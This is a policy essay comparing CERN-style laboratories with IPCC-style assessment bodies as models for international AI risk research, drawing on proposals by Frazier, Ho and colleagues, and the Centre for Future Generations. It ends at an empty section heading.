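# Should an international body on AI risk run its own laboratories or assess research done elsewhere?

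## The question, and what CERN and the IPCC are

Since 2017, researchers and policy experts have proposed several international scientific bodies to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these proposals borrow from one of two existing organisations. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives physicists from many countries shared machines on which to run experiments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published climate research and tells governments what the evidence supports, but runs no experiments of its own.

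Suppose a company releases a new AI system, and a health ministry wants to know whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. An international body could get access to the system, hire biologists and computer scientists, and run the experiment. Or it could collect the studies that universities, companies and government testers have already done, judge how good they are, and tell the ministry where the experts agree. The first approach is the laboratory model, in which a body employs or hosts researchers and carries out its own experiments. The second is the assessment model, in which a body reviews and summarises other people's research. A laboratory costs far more and needs the company's cooperation. An assessment is cheap, but the body has little to report if nobody has done the studies.

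### Four tasks that proposals run together

Plans for a "CERN for AI" or an "IPCC for AI" often combine several jobs. Four of them are worth distinguishing: doing research, testing particular models, summarising research, and enforcing rules.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, calls the research at issue "risk research", meaning work that aims to detect and measure the social, political, economic or environmental harms AI may cause, rather than to build or sell an AI system. He places this work near the "pure" end of a spectrum that runs from open-ended inquiry to product development. Scientists at that end can change direction when a finding calls for it, which makes them more likely to notice a danger that nobody was looking for. Companies have little commercial reason to fund such work, so it generally depends on public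 money. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, use a broader term, "AI safety research", which also covers remedies: training methods that make a system more reliable, and procedures for deploying it safely.

Testing is narrower than research. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and a tester runs evaluations on one named model and reports the results. Frazier compares this with car safety testing. At the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that grew out of the insurance industry, a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists designs and runs the crash tests on new vehicles. Crashing a new car into a barrier is a test, whereas working out how a collision injures a driver is research. In AI, the model tested is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose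 models at a given time. Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the frontier models of a year before were already outdated and widely available, so testers have to keep evaluating new ones. The work also takes compute, the processing power used to train, run and test models, and private companies hold a disproportionate share of it. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation dedicated to this kind of testing.

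Summarising research means reading what others have found, weighing it, and stating what the findings show together. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes synthesising evidence from forming consensus, and argues that AI policy has young institutions for synthesis but none for consensus. The distinction is useful because a literature review can present conflicting studies fairly and still leave the field as divided as before.

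Enforcing rules means checking whether developers comply with a standard and acting when they do not. Ho and colleagues put enforcement in a separate half of their scheme, alongside writing standards and controlling inputs such as advanced chips.

The categories overlap, mostly in testing. Ho and colleagues list evaluations of dangerous capabilities under research, and audits and evaluations under compliance monitoring. The experiment may be identical, but the company's reasons for cooperating are different. It might give scientists access to a model for a paper but refuse access to an inspector with power over the company's licence.

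Frazier treats CERN and the IPCC as two templates for an "international AI risk research initiative", although the IPCC summarises research and does none. He also leaves open whether his initiative would only evaluate models that companies submit, or would also develop ways of reducing the risks. He does acknowledge that every expansion of the mission may make members less willing to take part fully. Carnegie Endowment (2024) went further and concluded that no single institution or process could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the requirements conflict. It drew on a meeting of experts that Carnegie held with Oxford's AI Governance Institute.

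### CERN

According to CERN's *Who we are*, European science was no longer world-class at the end of the Second World War, and a handful of scientists imagined a shared European laboratory for atomic physics to help restore it. Governments signed CERN's founding convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, under the auspices of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The convention came into force on 29 September 1954, which CERN (2014) treats as its official founding date.

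Twelve governments signed CERN's founding treaty, though Frazier gives eleven founding members in one passage and twelve in another. An annex to the original treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), lists twelve states' shares of the early budget, from 0.97 per cent for Greece to 23.84 per cent each for France and the United Kingdom. CERN's *Our Member States* lists the same twelve as founders. Yugoslavia left in 1961, so Frazier's eleven may be the founders that are still members.

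The convention limited CERN to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work, ruled out work for military requirements, and obliged it to publish its results or make them generally available. It even specified the first two machines before the founders had a laboratory. These were a proton synchrotron for energies above ten gigaelectronvolts and a smaller synchro-cyclotron of about 600 million electronvolts, both of which accelerate protons so that physicists can study their collisions with matter. An AI body would start with a much vaguer task because, as Frazier points out, research on AI could take several quite different forms.

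Membership has roughly doubled since then. CERN now has 25 member states, most recently Estonia (2024) and Slovenia (2025), and 11 associate members, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and Ukraine. The United States and Japan are not members but hold observer status for the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre ring that is CERN's main machine.

Most of the people who do physics at CERN are employed elsewhere. In 2017, according to CERN's *Our people*, it had around 2,500 staff and more than 12,200 "users", scientists of 110 nationalities from institutes in over 70 countries. The staff design, build and run the accelerators and help with the experiments. The users come for a seminar, or for months or years, and many analyse the data from home. CERN spends much of its budget on building machines and covers only part of the cost of the experiments; funding agencies in member and non-member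 states pay the rest. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes CERN's primary function as supplying powerful hardware that would otherwise be prohibitively expensive. An AI equivalent would be closer to an enormous computing centre, with access to the best models, that visiting researchers share, so the phrase "CERN for AI" can mislead anyone who pictures a single large staff under one roof.

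CERN produces data, papers and occasionally a famous discovery, such as the Higgs boson. In 2025, ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the collider, recorded its biggest annual set of proton collisions and submitted 74 papers for publication, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025*.

### The IPCC

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it the same year. Governments wanted an authoritative account of what scientists knew about climate change, and some wanted to take part in producing it. Frazier recounts that putting scientists alone in charge proved unworkable, particularly because American officials were reluctant to cede authority on the subject to an international organisation made up mainly of scientists. The IPCC is instead an intergovernmental body, whose 195 member governments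 decide its budget, its work programme and the outline of its reports.

The IPCC published the first of those reports in 1990, and it directly informed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty on which later climate agreements are based. New assessments have typically followed every six or seven years. Each volume comes with a Summary for Policymakers, a short text that governments approve line by line. The IPCC aims to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". Its authors can tell governments what a given level of emissions would probably do, but they leave the governments to decide on the level. Ho and colleagues suggest that an AI body might adopt the same approach.

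The IPCC has a small secretariat in Geneva and far fewer staff than CERN. Scientists with jobs elsewhere write its reports as volunteers. About a hundred authors contributed to the first assessment, fewer than twenty of them from the Global South. For the recent assessment, Ho and colleagues count 234 scientists from 66 states, who drew on 14,000 papers. Those figures cover only the physical science volume, one of three main volumes, so the full author pool was larger. The operation is nevertheless cheap. According to Frazier, about twenty-five countries fund it voluntarily, and most of the budget pays for authors' flights to meetings.

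Unlike a laboratory, which can produce its own research, a panel like this needs existing research to assess. Other institutions paid for those 14,000 papers, and for the satellites, ocean buoys and supercomputers behind them. Ho and colleagues cited the figure in 2023 to show how little research there was, by comparison, on the risks of advanced AI.

### How the two became models for AI

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and neural scientist at New York University, called for a CERN for AI in 2017. In December 2018 the policy specialist Nicolas Miailhe argued for the IPCC model in an article called "Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence".

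The calls multiplied in 2023. In March the astronomer Martin Rees and two co-authors urged the G20 group of large economies to set up an international panel on technological change. In October Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and several others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, inspired by the IPCC. The same week Marcus returned to his idea in an essay on a CERN for AI and global governance, and the computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argued that Europe needed its own CERN for AI.

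Ho and colleagues, who included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had already compared the two models in July of that year. They described four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would convene experts to build consensus, as the IPCC does. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together with compute and access to advanced models, like CERN and ITER, the international nuclear fusion project. The other two would set standards and spread access to AI. The team did not choose between the commission and the project. They thought the commission's aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that it could build scientific consensus effectively, given the pace of the technology and the influence of politics. They worried that the safety project would struggle to get access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies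 building frontier systems. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, has since sorted the wider range of proposals by institutional model, with the critiques of each.

Some of this has moved beyond proposals. The UN General Assembly has set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, and the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both are much more like the IPCC than like CERN.

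Frazier's paper, published by the legal publication Lawfare in September 2024, directly compares the two organisations as templates for an AI body. His argument keeps returning to three matters. The first is agglomeration effects, the gains in output that come from having people and equipment close together. Frazier uses the term only once, to concede that an IPCC-style body would not produce them to the same degree. He gives far more space to the second, buy-in, which is the willingness of states and companies to join a body, pay for it, share with it and accept its findings. He doubts that governments competing for an advantage in AI would pool money, data and experts as CERN's founders did. The third is institutional design, meaning who votes, who pays, who picks the experts and how much governments can influence the work. Frazier judges an IPCC for AI the more feasible of the two, though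 neither is a perfect fit, and he thinks the choice between them matters less, for now, than getting AI risk research the attention it is due.

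## The case for an international laboratory

Most of the case for a laboratory comes from Frazier's reasons for wanting publicly funded, international research on AI risk, although he prefers an assessment body. Companies will do too little of this research on their own, and it requires computers, models and specialists that universities and most governments lack. Countries that pooled their money could afford more of all three, and a laboratory with no product to sell or national strategy to serve could publish whatever it found.

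### Why companies and single countries fall short

Economists would call risk research a public good, because people who didn't pay for it can still use the results. If a company works out how to stop its models from helping anyone make a pathogen and publishes the method, its competitors can copy it the next day. The public is then safer whichever model it uses, but only one company has paid for the work. Ho and colleagues conclude that AI safety "may be underfunded by default", and they see a shared laboratory as a place where many parties could contribute.

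The argument is that companies may do some of this research but will do less than the public needs. American car insurers are an exception. They pay for crash tests because safer cars mean fewer claims, as Frazier explains, though they began only after the dangers of cars had become obvious. AI has no clear equivalent of these insurers, who pay for a whole industry's accidents and therefore profit from preventing them.

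The work is also expensive. Frazier identifies data, compute and expertise as scarce. When he wrote in 2024, Meta was planning to spend billions of dollars on AI chips, while the US National Science Foundation had $140 million to divide among six AI projects, only some of them about risk. Companies also hire researchers away from universities, which leaves fewer professors to teach AI and so fewer graduates to recruit. An international body would have a larger pool to draw on, since AI talent is spread across many countries. The ten countries that published the most AI papers between 1997 and 2017 included China, the United States, India, Germany and Spain. Governments could also contribute data that AI companies have never had.

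Frazier uses American particle physics to warn against a rich country trying to do all this alone. In the 1980s the United States planned a "superconducting super collider" at a cost of $5 billion. In 1992 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for it, while CERN was working on a similar machine for nearly an eighth of the price. CERN's machine was cheaper partly because CERN already had a tunnel to put it in. Still, Europe's governments had kept a shared programme going for decades, while Congress struggled to agree on a national one.

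National laboratories also tend to have national purposes. Frazier examines the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers access to computing and data. It would serve only people based in the United States or affiliated with American organisations, and its drafters promoted it partly as a way to keep the country's lead in AI. He expects Congress to hold the researchers to that promise, even if it means they do less work on risk. Scientists in poorer countries would have to hope that a wealthier country lent them its equipment or studied their problems. Foreign experts and AI companies would have reasons not to work with a national laboratory.

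An international laboratory might find it easier to publish. Frazier points out that OpenAI decided what to disclose about GPT-4 at its release and withheld some information. A laboratory without trade secrets or state secrets of its own could describe its methods and results more freely, which would let other scientists find mistakes. This is the weakest part of the argument, however, because a laboratory that studies commercial models will hold other people's secrets, and companies can make confidentiality a condition of access.

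### How CERN's rules protect its research

CERN shows that governments can set up an international laboratory and then mostly leave its scientists alone. Frazier gives much of the credit to its convention. Because CERN does only fundamental research, its members have had little revenue to quarrel over. They also gave up little by accepting the ban on military work, since research on particle collisions could lead to weapons only indirectly, if at all. AI already has military uses, so the members of an AI laboratory would give up more under the same ban.

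The convention also requires CERN to "cooperate to the fullest possible extent" with laboratories in its member states, partly so they do not duplicate each other's work. Several members went further: they mothballed national physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to CERN.

The member states govern CERN through a Council. Each state sends two delegates, a science administrator and a leading scientist, but has one vote. Greece's vote counted for as much as France's from the start, though France paid many times more. The International Monetary Fund, by contrast, gives more votes to countries that contribute more. CERN's convention lets the Council decide without unanimity, but the delegates try to reach consensus and usually do.

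The Council appoints a director-general to run the laboratory, normally for a single five-year term. It typically chooses a European physicist with an established reputation and some experience of managing CERN, and does so a year in advance to ease the handover. A Scientific Policy Committee, whose members are elected by their peers on merit regardless of nationality, provides scientific advice. The researchers who use each machine form their own committees, which send representatives to a body that speaks for all CERN users.

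An AI laboratory with CERN's rules might find that a model made in its richest member state could help an amateur produce a pathogen. That state's government would have one vote in the Council, like every other, and scientists chosen for their ability would have advised on the research. These rules give limited protection, though, because CERN's Council formally controls its scientific activities as well as its administration, and the committees can only advise. CERN's scientists therefore also rely on the Council's restraint, and a council would find it harder to show restraint over a dangerous AI model than over particle physics.

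According to Chatham House, CERN explicitly inspired the design of research organisations in molecular biology and astronomy. Molecular biology is the more encouraging precedent for AI, since its discoveries often have commercial uses.

### A laboratory that studies companies' models

People who ask for a CERN for AI can have very different institutions in mind. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, draws five concepts from overlapping and competing accounts of what it would do. The paper proposes assessing them with Porter's five forces, a business strategy method that examines the pressure on an organisation from rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and buyers. The aim is to see which kind of laboratory might deliver the most value and what problems its founders would have to overcome.

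The main proposals differ largely in how much they expose the laboratory to two of those pressures, from suppliers and from rivals. A laboratory that studies existing models needs the companies that own them as suppliers. One that builds its own models depends less on those companies, but has to compete with them if it wants its models to be among the best.

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would mainly study existing models. It would have its own engineers and compute, and would get access to the models through agreements with their developers. Besides researching risks, it would work on remedies, including ways to monitor models after release and plans for handling accidents. Ho and colleagues hope that its equipment and international standing would attract scientists who would not otherwise work on AI safety.

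Ho and colleagues think that the AI Safety Project, unlike CERN, need not belong to governments. They expect the parties more worried about AI risk to start it, perhaps the American and British governments, the leading AI companies and civil society groups, because countries differ in how seriously they take the risk. Other countries would join later, and joining would make them more likely to recognise the research and act on it. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone. As a reward for joining, member states could jointly own its other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

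How much access the project needs depends on the experiment. To develop an evaluation, researchers can often question a model over the internet while it stays on the company's computers. But mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, requires the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. Ho and colleagues note, however, that interpretability researchers may not need the newest and most sensitive models. A company could therefore hand over the weights of an older model and allow only remote questioning of its latest one.

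This arrangement would make a laboratory possible without asking companies to hand over their most valuable property. It works less well if the dangerous behaviour appears only in the newest model and the researchers want to know what causes it. Even remote questioning carries some risk for the company, because a user can sometimes train another model on the answers to imitate the original. Ho and colleagues suggest dividing sensitive information among researchers, reviewing work internally and restricting membership. Restricting membership conflicts with their hope for a broad one, and they do not say how long the restriction would have to last.

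They also suggest a way to limit the loss of safety researchers from AI companies, one of their main worries about the project. Researchers could hold appointments at both the company and the laboratory, or stay at the company and advise the laboratory. The laboratory would then benefit from people who know how the latest systems work, but it would also employ people who were paid by the firms it studied, which weakens its claim to independence.

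### Laboratories that build their own models

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a different kind of CERN. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) write that the institution should pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up applications that benefit society. They also want it to improve Europe's economic competitiveness and security from the first day, and eventually to be capable of advancing the world's most powerful AI systems.

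The laboratory's research would fall into four areas. Foundational programmes would try to understand neural networks and make them more reliable, for example by designing systems with mathematical limits on what they can do. A second group of programmes would use the lessons to build large models. A third would apply AI to problems such as cybersecurity or managing electricity grids, and a fourth would develop hardware, including tamper-resistant features that help verify how people use AI chips.

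Petropoulos and colleagues would accept a success rate of only about ten per cent for the laboratory's programmes, provided that the successes were important enough. They borrow this approach from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives programme directors unusual freedom to choose partners and award grants. A new director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts. If the laboratory's leaders approved, the programme would run for five to seven years, with outside reviews at agreed stages. Most programmes would work through universities and companies across Europe. Dedicated teams in a secure central facility would handle dual-use work, which could be turned to harm or military advantage, and work that required years of close collaboration.

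The laboratory's governance would differ from CERN's in several ways. Its main board would have political representatives of the member countries but no scientists, whereas CERN's Council has both. Petropoulos and colleagues reason that AI is political anyway, and that an apparently neutral board would invite covert influence. Votes could depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. An executive director would handle daily business without interference from the board.

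Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board, protected from management influence, would audit the laboratory's strategic decisions and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on enlarging programmes and releasing models. It would also check compliance with a safety framework that requires stronger precautions as models become more capable. A separate plan would set out in advance when the laboratory's governance had to change, for instance if a planned release became unusually risky.

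Full members would be EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, and a few trusted others, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada as the obvious founders. They would vote and see the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and see only the less sensitive programmes. The board could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission. These rules would keep dangerous research more secure than CERN's openness would, but most of the world would have no vote on work that might affect it.

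The Centre puts the cost at €30–35 billion for the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member governments and private partners would provide most of the initial funding. Companies could later pay for particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property, license models, or rent spare computing capacity. To start quickly, Petropoulos and colleagues would make the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private partnership under EU law. Europe's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, started work in this form just ten months after it was proposed, but it has had trouble hiring. The EU's auditors found in a 2024 report, which the blueprint cites, that it had added only 21 staff, for a total of 36.

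The institution would mainly build trustworthy AI, though it would also have a substantial research programme on what makes AI untrustworthy. Petropoulos and colleagues reserve at least 25 per cent of compute and staff spending for the foundational programmes, because they fear that the money would otherwise go to work with quick results. If the same share applied to the whole budget, it would come to at least €7.5 billion over three years, a very large sum for research of this kind. But some foundational work, such as reducing the false statements that models make, would also improve products. The other three-quarters could go to models, applications and hardware.

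The ambition is plainer in the Centre's other publications. Its earlier report, International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, made the scientific problem of trustworthy AI the core mission, but its web summary, Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, begins with Europe's economy and promises the computing power to build "its own frontier AI models". Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would probably take some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at no more than five sites. A laboratory that only studied risks would need good equipment, but not as many chips as those companies.

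The case for combining research and assessment is reasonable. Researchers who train a model can examine it at every stage and change the training to see what happens, whereas an outsider usually receives the finished product. They also need nobody's permission to publish. The disadvantage is that the laboratory acquires some of the commercial motives it was meant to avoid. Under the blueprint, it would release its models openly at first, license more dangerous ones to approved firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers while selling access to them. A laboratory that earns money from a model has a reason to hope that its own safety tests go well. The expert boards are partly meant to guard against this conflict of interest, which CERN's founders did not have to address.

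Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, would go further and merge the separate efforts to build frontier AI into one highly secure, safe and transparent project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he compares AI development today to a world in which each building is built by one person who lacks the time and expertise to do it well, while laws and mutual distrust keep the builders from working together. Some distinguished architects in this world believe that a construction error could kill everyone. He argues that a team would make a better and safer building, though he is not certain that a merged project is the right overall plan for frontier AI.

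The merger would remove the difficulty that most troubles Ho and colleagues, because safety researchers and model builders would belong to the same project. Members would not have to skimp on testing for fear that another member might release a model first. But companies would have to give up far more than under an agreement on access, since they could no longer develop their best models separately. A rival outside the project could also revive the pressure to hurry. Brundage's project would carry out frontier development itself, with risk research as one part of the work.

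*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", build competitive models together. The Paris Peace Forum (2025), which published the same proposal, supports it by noting that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Countries without their own systems may have to depend on foreign ones, which would expose them to coercion. The *Blueprint* cites both Airbus and CERN as precedents. Airbus is the better comparison for this proposal because it competes with Boeing to sell aircraft, and the bridge powers would likewise compete by offering reliable AI to industries that hesitate to trust current products.

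Of these four proposals, only the AI Safety Project is primarily a laboratory for risk research. The others might do a lot of it, perhaps more than a small dedicated laboratory could afford, but their success would depend mainly on the models they built.

### There is no agreed next collider

Frazier worries that all of them would have a mission that keeps expanding, because AI researchers don't share a need for one machine. Particle physicists argue about how large the next collider should be, but they broadly agree that they need one. In AI, one group might want to test companies' models for dangerous capabilities, and another to invent safer ways of training. Gary Marcus and the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel have suggested tools to measure how much misinformation is in circulation and how much of it comes from AI. These are all sensible projects, but they need different staff and different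 data.

Petropoulos and colleagues reply that great research institutions often begin with an aspiration. CERN's founders wanted to stop European physicists from leaving for America and to bring a divided continent together, and could not promise a particular discovery. DeepMind, the AI company that is now part of Google, set out to "solve intelligence" without a detailed plan. On this view, a laboratory should settle its general purpose and then try several approaches at once, because nobody knows which will work. Each programme director would later have to present a strategy, a budget and measures of success.

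The reply is convincing about discoveries but less so about CERN. Its founders could not have known what they would find, but they had already agreed which accelerators to build, so governments could see what they were paying for and check whether they got it. The founders of an AI laboratory could similarly agree to build a computing centre, which researchers with quite different ideas could share. If one approach fails, they can use the same chips for another, at least for the four years or so that the chips last. Disagreement about experiments is therefore a smaller obstacle in AI than it would be in physics, where a collider built for the wrong energy is hard to use for anything else.

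Governments could agree to fund a shared computing centre without agreeing on what the laboratory is for. Some might want to measure the dangers of AI and others to build a European competitor to OpenAI, and they might discover this only after voting to buy the chips. Petropoulos and colleagues partly recognise the problem when they reserve a quarter of the laboratory's resources for foundational research. CERN's convention dealt with it more simply by limiting the whole organisation to one kind of work. The founders of an AI laboratory could let its scientists choose the experiments, but they would need to decide at the outset whether the laboratory would study models or sell them.

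## The case for a body that assesses existing research

An assessment body doesn't run experiments or sell anything. It uses research that universities, companies and governments have already paid for, so it can start work with a group of experts, a small secretariat and a list of questions. Its budget is modest, and governments would find its account of the evidence awkward to reject because they helped to produce it. The main thing an AI body would copy from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is its procedure for writing such accounts, which the IPCC has been refining since 1988.

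### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC divided its authors into three working groups for its Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013 and 2014. Working Group I assessed the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts, and Working Group III ways to limit it.

Each report begins with a scoping meeting, where scientists and some users of IPCC reports draft an outline. Under IPCC procedures (IPCC, 2013), the member governments then decide whether to produce the report and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget. The outline contains only chapter titles and short lists of topics, but governments still argue about it. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, reports in *Governmental Approval* that governments have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel". In some cases, oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main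 causes of climate change. Governments approved the outlines for the Fifth Assessment in October 2009, and Working Group I's outline had 14 chapters (IPCC, 2018).

Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, and the working group's bureau, an elected committee, selects from the nominees. The bureau can also add experts whom nobody nominated but whose publications it knows. It has to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mixture of newcomers and people who have worked on IPCC reports before. Each team should normally include at least two authors from developing countries. According to the IPCC's *Working Group I Fact Sheet* (2014), Working Group I received more than 1,000 nominations from 63 countries and had 209 lead authors, who invited over 600 other experts to contribute on particular points. The IPCC (2024) also allows experts from industry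 on its author teams. Under the same rules, a government could nominate the chief scientist of its leading AI company, and the bureau could turn that person down.

The authors then read the literature and write a draft. Working Group I cited over 9,200 publications, giving priority to peer-reviewed work. Authors must point out disagreements among scientists when each side has significant support. They also use "calibrated" language, in which the confidence they express in a finding depends on how strong the evidence is and how far the studies agree.

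Only experts review the first draft of an IPCC report. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register. Nearly 1,500 people registered for Working Group I, and 659 of them sent comments. The authors then revised the chapters and drafted a Summary for Policymakers, and 800 experts and 26 governments commented on this second version. Finally, 32 governments sent 1,855 comments on the last draft of the summary. The authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the finished report. Two to four review editors for each chapter, who cannot be its authors, check that the authors have taken the comments seriously.

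The IPCC's own documents confirm the figures of 659, 800 and 26 that Frazier uses to show how widely it consults. They also support his total of more than 142,000 comments on the whole Fifth Assessment. The IPCC (2018) counts 142,631, excluding governments' final comments on Working Group I's summary. The governments' participation is less impressive than the experts'. Only 38 governments, about a fifth of the membership, commented on Working Group I's drafts at any stage. Most members gave their views, if at all, only when they met to approve the summary.

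They did this in Stockholm over five days in September 2013. At an approval session, the delegates go through the summary line by line while the authors sit on a podium and respond to requests for changes. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they may discuss it with the authors at the back of the room or in the corridor, in what the IPCC calls a "huddle". A larger disagreement goes to a contact group, which can meet for several days and has one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Delegates who still cannot agree may record their differences or delete the sentence. De Pryck explains that they generally can't rewrite it against the authors' wishes without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism.

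The full report is far too long to approve this way, so governments "accept" it instead, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced. Its cover must say that they have not approved it in detail. The authors remain responsible for the chapters. If they have to change a chapter afterwards to match the approved summary, they must list the changes for the governments.

### What governments' approval is worth

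In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN climate summit that all the world's governments had approved the latest assessment and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". The hope is that a government that has approved a finding will not dispute it later in treaty negotiations. De Pryck regards this approval as one of the main reasons policymakers hold the IPCC in high regard. She also finds that most of the governments' comments make the summary clearer, and that some usefully check authors who write too abstractly.

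Suppose an AI assessment found that one kind of model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the country whose companies built such models wanted that finding removed. Its delegates would have to make their case to the authors and to other governments whose citizens the pathogen might kill. They might well get weaker wording, but once they had agreed to it, they would find it difficult to say at the next summit that nobody knew whether the danger was real. A laboratory could produce better evidence of the same danger, but the government could say that it didn't trust the laboratory.

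The authors have some power in these sessions too. The philosopher John Broome, who worked on the Fifth Assessment, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the report that combined the three groups' findings. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

Approval does not commit a government to much, though. In 2018 the United States joined other governments in approving the summary of the IPCC's special report on global warming of 1.5°C, then stated for the record that this did not mean endorsing all the findings. At that year's UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. Governments can also add caveats during the approval session until a statement is too general to be of much use.

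Still, others can use an approved summary even if governments do not act on it. Civil society groups have begun to cite IPCC summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. A government that approved a statement about AI risk might similarly have that statement cited against it in court.

### Frazier's argument for an IPCC for AI

Frazier settles on the IPCC model partly by ruling out alternatives. He complains that governments are trying to regulate AI before they understand it. In 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation but was much vaguer about how to study the risks. He adds that the EU's AI Act neglected risk research altogether. He would replace this approach with a "research-regulation cycle", in which scientists study the risks and turn their findings into recommendations, governments base regulation on those recommendations,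 and the regulation funds research into whatever remains unclear. He fears that laws made without this research will go out of date or change the technology for the worse.

Frazier models the cycle on car safety, where the order of research and regulation is less tidy than he suggests. Engineers design crash tests using reports of real accidents, and American regulators have updated the rules for reporting crashes as well as the standards for building cars. Regulation therefore helped produce the evidence for further regulation. AI companies also hold information that researchers may never see unless a law requires the companies to report it. A government could pass such a law now and wait for the research before deciding which models to restrict. Frazier's argument is more persuasive against detailed rules on how to build AI than against a duty to report what has gone wrong.

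Lawfare published his paper in a series funded by the Knight Foundation, an American charity, and Meta, which develops AI models. According to a note at the end of the paper, the funders did not choose the topics or authors and had no editorial role. A company in Meta's position might welcome the advice to put research before regulation, though perhaps not the proposal for an independent body to study its products.

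Frazier then argues that the research should be international, because smaller bodies lack money, experts and independence. Frazier's local example is CalCompute, a public computing service that state senator Scott Wiener proposed for California. Wiener said it would foster innovation by small businesses, so risk research would have had to compete with commercial work. His bill also allowed the service to take private donations, and Frazier worries that donors could attach conditions and steer the research.

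The argument about money mostly supports a laboratory, since an assessment body does not need to buy the computers that only a group of countries could afford. The arguments about expertise and independence apply to both kinds of body. An American panel might read the same papers as an international one and reach the same conclusions, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept them.

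Frazier then rules out a CERN for AI as unlikely to work. CERN's founders were a small group of neighbouring countries with similar values, at a time when governments were unusually willing to create international organisations. They agreed to automatic increases in their contributions, with no guarantee that CERN would spend a fair share of the money in each country. He doubts that governments would be as generous with AI, which many of them see as a source of wealth and military strength. Even allies limit what they share with each other. US law barred Japanese nationals from sensitive research sponsored by the US government, and American officials considered Japan's protection of secret information inadequate.

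An assessment body would require much less of governments than a shared laboratory. Frazier imagines "concentrated sprints" in which international experts analyse the latest research and, with guidance from governments, agree on the most pressing risks and possible ways to reduce them. AI research could stay in the many countries where it already takes place. American and Chinese scientists whose governments would never let them share a computing centre could still write a chapter together about published papers from both countries. Frazier is surely right that governments would agree to this more readily.

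### What he concedes

Frazier concedes that a laboratory would have agglomeration effects, because the leading experts would spend time together, work on the same projects and challenge each other's views. IPCC authors travel to working group meetings but keep their jobs elsewhere. He also accepts that consensus may lead authors to state a finding less strongly than they otherwise would, but he thinks the IPCC's record shows that hostile scrutiny of a disputed finding makes up for this.

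Frazier is most worried about relying on volunteers. Scientists who have written IPCC reports describe the work as "intense, stressful, and unsustainable", even though the assessments are six or seven years apart. An AI body would have to report far more often if legislators were to use its findings, and AI experts can earn a lot of money elsewhere. He therefore expects the body would have to invest in recruiting and keeping experts. It would also need a steadier income than the IPCC, whose donors give voluntarily and can withdraw.

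Some countries have few AI experts to nominate, which makes a representative panel harder to assemble. About 40 per cent of the authors in the IPCC's recent assessment represented the Global South, up from fewer than a fifth in its first. Frazier wants an AI body to do better, and suggests that it might spend some of its funds on regional AI research centres so that more countries could train their own experts.

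He also thinks checking and summarising AI research may require more capital than the same work on climate change, and he wants the body to invest in the "technical infrastructure necessary to analyze the latest AI research". If this means rerunning a company's published test to check the result, the assessors will be doing experiments.

With all these additions, the body would no longer be very cheap, because it would have to recruit scarce experts, buy equipment and pay for research centres abroad. It would probably still cost much less than the €30–35 billion that the Centre for Future Generations wants for its laboratory, but the IPCC's tiny budget is a poor guide to what it would cost.

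### Do his lessons support his choice?

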